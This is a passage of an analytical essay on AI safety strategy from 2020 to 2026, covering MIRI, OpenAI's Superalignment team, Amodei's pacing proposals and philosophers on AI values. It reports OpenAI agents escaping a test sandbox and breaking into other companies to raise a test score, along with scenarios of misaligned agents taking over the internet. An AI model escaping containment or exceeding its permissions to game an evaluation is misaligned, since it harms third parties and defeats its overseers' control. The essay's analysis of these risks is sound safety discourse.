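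MIRI was giving up only on the program it had begun in 2017, and its older work on the foundations of reasoning continued. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, was developing a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses about the world is exactly right. Because most of the failed research was secret, outsiders cannot judge whether another team might have succeeded. Lack of money does not seem to have been the problem, since MIRI spent about $7.4 million that year and saw no need for a winter fundraiser. Its leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives other researchers had proposed.

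In an April 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, but that people should keep working to improve their slim chances. He listed his reasons in a second post that June. He no longer asked for a mathematical proof of Friendliness, and would have accepted any method that gave people good grounds to think a powerful AI would not kill everyone. He also thought CEV was far too complicated for a first attempt. He still believed the problem was solvable in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence within months, but that they would not have a century to work it out, or the chance to learn from failed attempts.

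Yudkowsky still believed that Friendliness had to be solved before AGI was built, but he no longer expected anyone to manage it. Legg had predicted in 2008 that solving Friendliness would take longer than building AGI, and Yudkowsky now largely agreed, though he disagreed with Legg about what to do. MIRI changed its strategy in 2024.

Christiano published a reply to Yudkowsky in June 2022. He agreed that AI might well cause a catastrophe and that people were badly prepared. But he thought Yudkowsky was conflating the claim that people must succeed on the first attempt that really matters with the claim that they can learn little from experiments before it. Christiano accepted something like the first claim but rejected the second. He expected researchers to learn a good deal from the failures of weaker systems, and to get substantial help from AI before it was powerful enough to take over.

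## 2023 to 2026: deadlines set by companies, campaigns and lawmakers

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced that it intended to solve the alignment problem in four years, by the summer of 2027. Fifteen months earlier, Yudkowsky had written that humanity was not going to solve it. The Singularity Institute had always treated its own deadline as unknown.

### OpenAI's four years

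Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new Superalignment team. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and admitted they had no way to steer it or keep it from "going rogue". Their existing methods depended on people judging a model's answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. They therefore needed a new method before such a system existed, which is the ordering claim. They did not explain why they set a four-year deadline, though finishing in 2027 would have left a margin before the end of the decade.

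In "Introducing Superalignment" (2023), OpenAI called alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and did not accept the claim that it was a philosophical one. It told machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" Bostrom had given similar career advice to mathematicians and philosophers nine years earlier.

The team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Other AIs would help grade its training work when that work was too hard for people to grade. The team would then search automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the automated researcher had to be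 trustworthy, and would then solve "the rest of the problem."

Good had suggested in 1982 that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it their questions. OpenAI's plan was more cautious because it began with a machine no cleverer than its makers. Leike said in an interview that people today might never be able to align something vastly smarter than themselves, but only had to align the next generation of AI, which was much easier. The safety activist Connor Leahy told the South China Morning Post that the plan was fundamentally flawed, because the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to do safety research. Shapira argued for a pause in the opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Leahy's objection depends on human-level AI already being too dangerous to test, and nobody knew in 2023 whether it was.

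OpenAI also said that to show it had succeeded, it would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments. This is a much lower standard than the mathematical proof Yudkowsky had wanted in 2008, but outsiders could apply it.

The team's useful published work included a December 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues had a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. With their best method, GPT-4 did about as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, which was far better than its supervisor but below its own full ability.

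Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. The episode shows how easily a company can drop a deadline it set for itself, although it is weak evidence about whether four years would have been enough.

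About seven months of the original four years remain. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, in effect gave a progress report in a statement that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted that September. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer."

### MIRI turns to stopping

AI safety research meets its deadline if it finds an answer before advanced AI is built. People can try to speed up the research, as OpenAI did in 2023, or delay the AI. MIRI had spent two decades trying to find an answer, but by 2020 it had given up on its main research program. In January 2024 it announced that its top priority would be delaying advanced AI.

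MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. Its staff had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment "in time", and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt work on the most capable models. They wanted the halt to last a very long time, until the world found some realistic way forward. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* summarized the reasoning in a comment: "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work."

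In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) said MIRI's new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late." By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together. In November 2025, its governance researchers published a draft international agreement whose title expresses the ordering claim in the words "premature creation."

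In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected this policy because he expected faster computers to put AI within reach of anyone who ignored a ban. Building a leading model now takes large data centers full of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips. His worry still applies, though, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. A treaty that limited only chips would need tighter limits every few years, or restrictions on research as well.

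MIRI kept the ordering claim throughout but changed its mind about who has to act on it. Developing a theory needs a few dozen able people and some money, while a worldwide halt needs cooperation between governments that agree on very little.

### Three texts from 2025

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained model. Developers mostly do not know this, because they did not write the model's workings by hand. Amodei hoped researchers could succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power."

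Amodei said he would bet on a reliable way of diagnosing problems inside even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the diagnostic method would arrive three to nine years too late. Anthropic set a nearer goal for itself, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei asked other companies to put more effort into interpretability research. He also suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead over China, and that they could use part of that lead to get interpretability right before building very powerful systems.

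This makes the ordering claim about a particular piece of science instead of the theory of Friendliness. Like Yudkowsky's 2006 version, it is a claim about understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", everyone on Earth will die. By their argument, a different kind of understanding has to come first. They set no date for reaching it and did not think the present companies could get there by hurrying. They wanted an international ban under which owning even nine of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring would be illegal, and suggested using the time gained to make people smarter, as Wei Dai had suggested in 2013.

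The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The earliest signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with politicians and celebrities whose views otherwise differ widely. The institute had called only for research in its 2015 letter and for a six-month pause in its 2023 letter.

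The second condition is new. The early essays were about whether a machine would work as its makers intended, and nobody at the Singularity Institute proposed asking the public whether to build it. A team could in principle finish the theory and still not meet this condition.

Both conditions are also vague. The signers did not say how broad the consensus must be or who would measure it, and AI researchers have disagreed about the danger for as long as they have discussed it. Someone who wants superintelligence soon will see this as an indefinite ban. The signers might answer that if experts cannot agree a machine is safe, it should not be built. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a Continuations post by a later signer, proposes a more concrete measure, a deal between the United States and China to limit the electrical power of new data centers, which would be crude but easy to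 check from outside.

### The employees' letter

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable." By the end of July many people in the industry wanted to be able to stop or slow it.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a sealed test system onto the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels."

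A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the statement. The company believes that at some point AI may be speeding up so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

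The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably explains why so many could sign. But they did claim in the letter that the ability to slow down has to exist before anyone needs it. Mowshowitz argued that without groundwork "it will be too late". Companies and governments would need ways to verify that everyone was complying, and those take time to develop. This argument is easier to defend than the one about theory, because people know roughly what inspection involves from banking and arms control, and because preparing for a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary does little harm.

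Labs need outside help with this because each may be better off racing no matter what the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Hibbard told Yudkowsky in 2003 that politics could not be left out, and the employees reached much the same view from inside the companies.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) publicly changed his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying he wanted to slow the growth of AI's abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI had already been asking for a slower race for days, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

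Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building it. The second was that he thought a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, equally misaligned but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, which would be between March and September 2027.

He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Legg had likewise warned in 2008 against working on safety without a concrete design. If both are right, the most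 valuable time for safety work is just before the deadline, and it makes more sense to lengthen that period than an earlier one.

The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into a proposal for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule tying further progress to safety. The last principle, which is closest to the ordering claim, would let the government block a company from training or deploying a model above some level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

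The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that the company would still use new models for safety and security work during those two weeks, and that it had postponed training its next model from November until at least January.

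Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much the proposals would delay AI progress, using a forecasting model that he and others at the AI Futures Project had built. If the wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every improved model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would delay the same two events by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The postponed training run made a difference of two or three days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate. All of these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

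In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation, supposing that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, which he considered grossly inadequate. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to about a year to a year and a half, which is close to the year or two that Amodei wanted and several times Lifland's estimate. The total exceeds Lifland's largely because Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that all progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model. Lifland's figures are therefore probably nearer the truth, and the speed limit alone would probably not provide the time that Amodei said was needed.

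Amodei's reason for not waiting longer on his own is that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the extra year or two he hoped for is longer than the American lead, so either China slows down too, the United States gives up its lead, or the safety work gets less time than he thought it should have.

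Lifland drew that conclusion and also thought that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with the research, and would probably require a deal with China. He wanted companies to pause research now and governments to negotiate. He wrote that the overall goal should be to prevent dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely." Apart from MIRI's own publications, this is the fullest statement of the ordering claim in the 2026 debate. Häggström thought Anthropic should not wait for a deal, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

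Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, made the more basic objection that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that careful builders can make the risks very small. The length of a reasonable delay depends on whether Amodei is right. A year may well be enough if alignment is mostly a matter of care and good engineering, but it will change very little if alignment needs the sort of theory MIRI failed to produce in twenty years.

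On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, they warned that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." They were suggesting that beyond some point even solving the problem might not be enough, whereas the ordering claim implies that people can go ahead once they have solved it.

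In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Superalignment team had also wanted an automated researcher, but for alignment. An automated AI researcher could work on building AI or on aligning it, and which gets done first depends on what the company asks for. OpenAI has kept a target date for building AI but has named no new one for solving alignment. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 similarly had a target year for the AI but none for its goals.

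### Regulatory capture, and a ban

The companies' proposals met with little enthusiasm in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI czar, was the most prominent critic. In September he said that labs were free to slow down on their own and should stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought AI should be kept safe by product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them, rather than by requiring government approval of models. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." After the November essay he called Amodei's plan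 "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its advantage, for example by getting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

Amodei had anticipated the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote in September that Anthropic supported regulation even when this drew the accusation, but he did not answer it then. He came closer to answering it in the November essay, where he opposed letting a federal law override stricter state laws in most areas. He also wrote that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability was necessary but not enough. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei did not ask for weaker state laws, protection from lawsuits or burdens on small rivals, which a company trying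 to capture its regulator would normally want.

This does not fully answer the charge. Rules that slow every leading lab equally also preserve their ranking, and Anthropic has already done some of what it wants the law to require. Its shares rose about 8% on the day of the essay, though they had fallen the week before and investors may have had other reasons. Sacks's reliance on liability has a larger problem. Courts award damages after the harm, so liability works only for accidents that leave somebody to sue and a company able to pay. The claim that safety work has to come first is about accidents that leave nobody to sue or no company able to pay. Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether that claim is true.

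Some lawmakers wanted to go much further than the companies. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the list of traits covers systems people already use.

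That is a real drawback, but any ban of this kind will have some version of it. If nobody can tell exactly where superintelligence begins until a machine reaches it, lawmakers have to set the legal limit lower, and the ban may cover useful systems. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the process that worries both Lifland and Amodei and leave most existing products alone. Even that may be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

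### Bostrom on when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper by Bostrom, who coined the phrase "philosophy with a deadline," considers when people alive now should want superintelligence to arrive. It leaves future generations out of the calculation. Bostrom compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because without such an advance everyone alive today will die within about a century.

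Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and a superintelligence could keep people as healthy as they were at twenty. At a twenty-year-old's risk of death, they would live about 1,400 years on average. If the choice is between launching now and never, launching gives people a longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

People can also delay the launch to do more safety work. A rough calculation, much simpler than Bostrom's models, illustrates the trade-off. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and an 80% chance of giving people very long lives, a year's delay lowers existing people's average chance of a very long life by about 0.6 percentage points (0.75% of 80%). The delay is worth it if a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than that. Launch should therefore wait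 while safety work is cutting the risk by five points a year, but not once progress slows to half a point.

Bostrom expected safety work to go fastest once researchers had the actual system to study. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

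The paper's position is far from the patience Bostrom recommended to Miles in 2014, but it is less of a reversal than it looks. He had already noted in *Superintelligence* that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry. The paper works out that view in detail, but he did not retract the view that future generations count as well. On that view, a delay of decades is a tiny loss compared with losing the whole future, so the older advice still follows.

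The paper revises the ordering claim by moving the crucial safety work from before AGI to the gap between building it and using it fully. That gap exists only if people can keep a finished system from doing harm while they study it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so this period may be less safe than Bostrom's harbor slogan suggests.

### The texts side by side

The table compares what each writer or group wanted to happen first.

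| Text | What must come first | By when | Who sets the date | Work faster or delay AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023 | The core technical solution for aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | OpenAI | Work faster |
| MIRI, 2024 | Some realistic path forward | No date | Governments, by agreement | Delay |
| Amodei, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, 2025 | A reliable way to find problems inside models | 2027 as a first goal | Anthropic | Work faster, with a little delay |
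| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A far better understanding of AI | No date | Governments, by treaty | Delay |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | No date | Scientists and the public | Delay |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Tools for slowing AI down | Before anyone needs them | The US government, with the labs | Prepare to delay |
| OpenAI's research target, 2026 | No safety condition; the target is an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI | Build AI faster |
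| Amodei, November 2026 | Safety gains to match each gain in ability | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | A government agency | Delay briefly |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | No date | The labs, under shared limits | Delay if the proof is missing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | A legal ban on superintelligence and its precursors | When it becomes law | Congress | Delay |
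| Bostrom, 2026 | A short period of safety work on a finished system | Between AGI and full deployment | The rate of progress on safety | Hurry, then delay briefly |

Companies set the firm dates, all of them for finishing something. The people who want the longest delays name conditions instead of dates. This makes sense, since someone who does not know how long a problem will take cannot honestly promise a date, but it makes their proposals less persuasive to anyone who wants to know when the delay would end.

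### Borrowing and likeness

Some of these texts come directly from the early essays. Yudkowsky wrote the 2001 argument and co-wrote the 2025 book, and MIRI was formerly called the Singularity Institute. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Puerto Rico conference, released the Statement on Superintelligence.

The early writers' influence on OpenAI is also on record, though not in its announcements. Altman recommended Bostrom's book on his blog in 2015, and in February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. According to Shapira's article, one member of the Superalignment team called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team, using a word usually credited to Yudkowsky. But *Introducing Superalignment* cites none of the early writers and does not mention philosophy. Its writers had almost certainly met the argument, but the text does not show which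 version they had in mind.

Amodei's case is less clear. He heard the argument from Tallinn in 2011 and from Yudkowsky in 2013, and was among those raising doubts both times. In the November essay he traced his own work on AI's risks to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which cites Bostrom and MIRI but has a different aim. He says the speed of recent progress and the break-in at Hugging Face convinced him in 2026. This suggests that he reached a similar conclusion from events rather than by adopting an old theory. Parekh did refer back to I. J. Good when explaining the same essay to investors.

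The closest match, which nobody seems to have remarked on, is between Yudkowsky's controlled ascent of 2001 and Amodei's waiting period. The controlled ascent made a self-improving program stop after a certain number of changes so that its programmers could catch up. The waiting period stops a company from using a new model to build the next one, for much the same reason. There is no sign that Amodei took the idea from *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky's program stayed off until people had reviewed what it had become. Unless the agency extends it, Amodei's wait ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone has learned what they needed to know.

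## Since 2014: what became of the philosophical questions

Most people who called for safety work to come first between 2023 and 2026 meant engineering, inspection or law. OpenAI called alignment a machine-learning problem, and Amodei wanted a reliable way to find faults inside models. Hardly anyone outside the early AI safety circle repeated Muehlhauser's warning that philosophical mistakes could be fatal.

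One reason is that the goal had become narrower. CEV was a plan for an AI that would act for all of humanity, so its builders needed a sound account of what people want. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field* pointed out that Yudkowsky's circle had long ago given up on building a Friendly AI first because they thought it was too difficult. They hoped instead for an AI with a single job, such as enforcing a ban on other AI or copying human minds into computers. Its designers would presumably need decision theory, but not ethics or much of the rest of philosophy.

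Language models also changed what builders had to write down. In 2003 Yudkowsky thought a theory of Friendliness would have to describe everything in terms of physical things and computations. A modern model learns from text how people use words like "honest" and "harm", so a company can ask it to be honest without having a theory of honesty. Whether the model then behaves honestly seems to be an empirical question.

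Some philosophical questions remain unsettled, and people disagree about how many must be resolved before superintelligence. One example is whether an AI's own welfare matters morally. If AI systems can suffer, companies may be mistreating them in enormous numbers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously in *The stakes of AI moral status* (2025), but notes that treating machines as if they mattered when they do not could also do harm. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) called it premature to devote important resources to the question while AI was already causing harm through bias and disinformation.

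### Dai: learning how to do philosophy

Dai had argued in 2013 that no team could expect to get enough philosophy right. By February 2019 he was slightly more hopeful, because other people had suggested two new ways to avoid the problem. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) describes them alongside his original three. People might halt technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AIs might stay under their users' control, and enough of those users might care about philosophy to get the answers eventually. Dai still found it hard to see any of the five working without something going wrong.

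Dai thought the bottleneck was metaphilosophy, an understanding of what people are doing when they do philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he observed that philosophers helped work out the scientific method, which let people solve scientific problems much faster than if philosophers had tackled them one at a time. He wanted a similar advance for philosophy, so that people would understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as they understand mathematical proof.

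Dai explained why the obvious shortcut, training a machine to imitate philosophers, might fail by dividing their reasoning into three parts. Philosophers propose arguments, they judge them, and the arguments they encounter change how they do both. A machine might learn to judge arguments from examples. Learning to propose them is harder because there are few examples, and no training data records the third part because it happens inside people's heads. Developers might therefore train a model only to judge arguments, then have a computer search for the ones it scores highest. Some of those could be bad arguments that score highly only because of the model's mistakes.

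Language models have since been trained on more philosophy than any person could read, which makes the shortage of examples less serious but does not help much with the part that nobody can observe. One commenter proposed building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning until their conclusions agreed with one another and with those of careful people. Dai replied that the models might all fail on some class of problems that nobody had yet recognized.

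In the discussion of Dai's argument, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked why people could not build an AI that accepts correction and then work on metaphilosophy with its help, since whatever they can do now should be easier with such an assistant. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so an AI built by people who had made little progress on it would probably not be much use. He also expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy. Shah replied that philosophy already lags behind technology, so what matters is whether AI would widen the gap. He suggested that people are only just capable of philosophy, so machines might have more room to improve on them there.

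Dai replied that he expected developers to invest in technical ability because customers pay for it. The record since then mostly supports him. AI has made its most impressive advances in mathematics and programming, where developers can check the answers and customers want the results. But this only shows that technical ability came first, and Shah could still be right about how far machines can go in philosophy.

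In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023), Dai wondered why almost nobody had joined him in working on metaphilosophy, and described what four people had told him, mostly in private. One expected the first aligned AGI to make it possible to upload human minds, which could then do the philosophy. Another was fairly sure of having a solution but was too busy to write it up. The other two thought about the subject in the background, or considered it important but were better suited to other work. Dai wrote that this was pretty far from "humanity has got this handled."

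Connor Leahy, who had criticized OpenAI's Superalignment plan that summer, gave Dai a blunter explanation. He argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and he expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. He doubted that there was a correct way to do philosophy at all. He thought that in any case humanity first had to avoid going extinct within five years.

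Dai replied that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and that he personally was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in some narrow technical sense. Another reader argued that Leahy's doubt itself implies a deadline. If there is no correct way to do philosophy, people cannot count on a smarter machine to discover it, so they would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing anything over. The logic seems right to me, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to make that decision well.

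Applied to AI welfare, Dai's view means that people need more than a yes or no answer. They have to be able to tell a good argument about machine suffering from a merely persuasive one, because they will be acting on their conclusion for a very long time. Dai commented under Carlsmith's essay that it was very puzzling how few people worked on this ability. Someone replied that nearly everybody is hopelessly confused about such questions and sees no promising way to make quick progress. That is the most practical objection to Dai's program. He had admitted in 2023 that he was not getting far by himself, and he has since put more of his hope in delay.

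### Ord and MacAskill: putting off what cannot be undone

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both then philosophers at Oxford, had proposed what they called the long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as it needed to decide what to do with the future. Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks the reflection should ideally last thousands of years, and he estimates that people could wait up to millions of years without losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

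It was unclear for years whether superintelligence was supposed to come before or after the reflection. Dai asked Ord about this in July 2026, in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), and Ord answered that he had pictured the reflection coming first and thought MacAskill had too. In his picture, people would use narrower and safer tools during the reflection ("think Wikipedia and theorem provers"), and most new technology could go ahead. Only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, would have to wait until people had judged the risk to be low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version.

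So Ord would have people settle a great deal of philosophy before superintelligence, but not by a particular year, because the reflection would postpone its arrival. The urgent task is political, since somebody must get the world to wait.

Dai doubted that time to think would be enough. In his post he listed ways in which people are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't notice, they fall for plausible arguments, and much of their morality is a competition for status. Even a humanity safe from every other risk might settle permanently on a false view, or end the reflection early out of overconfidence. Ord mostly agreed, and regarded fixing these flaws as part of the reflection. He expected such mistakes to become permanent slowly enough for people to notice them. He argued that humanity had made moral progress for three thousand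 years, often with only a few scattered people free to think about it.

Both men base their hopes on that record, but one commenter suggested that people may behave better now because technology has made decency easier. A rich person in 2026 can pay for small chores and has machines for much of the rest, while a nobleman in 1526 had more use for slaves. If that explains most of the improvement, the record is weak evidence of what further thought would achieve. Another commenter worried that the outcome would depend on the order in which people encountered new facts and ideas, so that two equally careful reflections could end in fierce disagreement. Both objections are good reasons to doubt that a long reflection would reach the right answer, but they don't justify hurrying, because a quick decision has the same weaknesses and leaves less time to correct them.

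A harder problem is that nobody has arranged the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers what to do if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people could not always leave these to later AI systems. One such decision is how to treat digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. The paper's practical advice is meant to keep good choices available and does not require a finished moral theory.

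MacAskill has also written about "viatopia", a state of the world from which people would almost certainly go on to reach a good future. Unlike Ord's reflection, it comes after superintelligence. Dai objected that viatopia seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough that everyone comes to agree on the right way to deliberate. A possible answer is that good institutions could let people live with their disagreements. In Forethought's June 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether that would be enough.

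AI welfare shows a problem with postponing philosophical questions. A company that runs millions of copies of a model while philosophers reflect is already acting on an answer, and if the copies can suffer, their suffering can't be undone. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, an essay on a Substack about digital minds, recommends not creating systems that might be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. It compares this to vaccination, which does a great deal of good even when it doesn't eliminate a disease, and suggests that bans could be local, temporary and imperfectly enforced. This fits Ord's approach well, but it still requires someone to judge which systems might be moral patients, which is a large part of the original question.

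### Carlsmith: a few answers now, and AI for the rest

Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he writes about these matters in his own name. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, he considered how to get AI to do good "conceptual research", his term for work that is hard to check by experiment or formal proof. He applied the same approach to philosophy in early 2026, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

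He agreed that a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness, moral status and decision theory right. But he denied that people have to solve them now, or even "meta-solve" them by finding a procedure they are confident in. He wrote that people "need to take the next few steps well", which they could do without knowing the whole path. He thought some people in the field had confused aligning AI with guaranteeing the entire future in advance.

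Carlsmith's argument depends on distinguishing recoverable mistakes from unrecoverable ones. People often get philosophical questions wrong, such as whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person. These mistakes sometimes do great harm, but people can recover from them. The AI behaviors most likely to cause permanent disaster, such as killing everyone or escaping onto other computers, can be recognized as bad without sophisticated philosophy. Yudkowsky had worried that an AI pursuing any concept to the limit would find strange cases its makers never intended. Carlsmith answered that a concept only has to hold up under the pressure a particular AI will actually put on it. An AI that tries to be honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to reach the strange cases.

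Philosophy remains important to Carlsmith because AIs will have to apply human concepts to new situations. One example is the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case, yet people care how it is done. An AI would then have to learn a specifically human way of reasoning, and could not work out the answer as it might in physics. He expected advanced AIs to be able to reason this way, but was more worried about whether they would be disposed to.

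He proposed that developers first build AIs that do not go rogue and that can help with tasks where slightly alien values are tolerable, including much alignment research. People would then use those AIs to work on the more delicate questions, such as policy on settling space.

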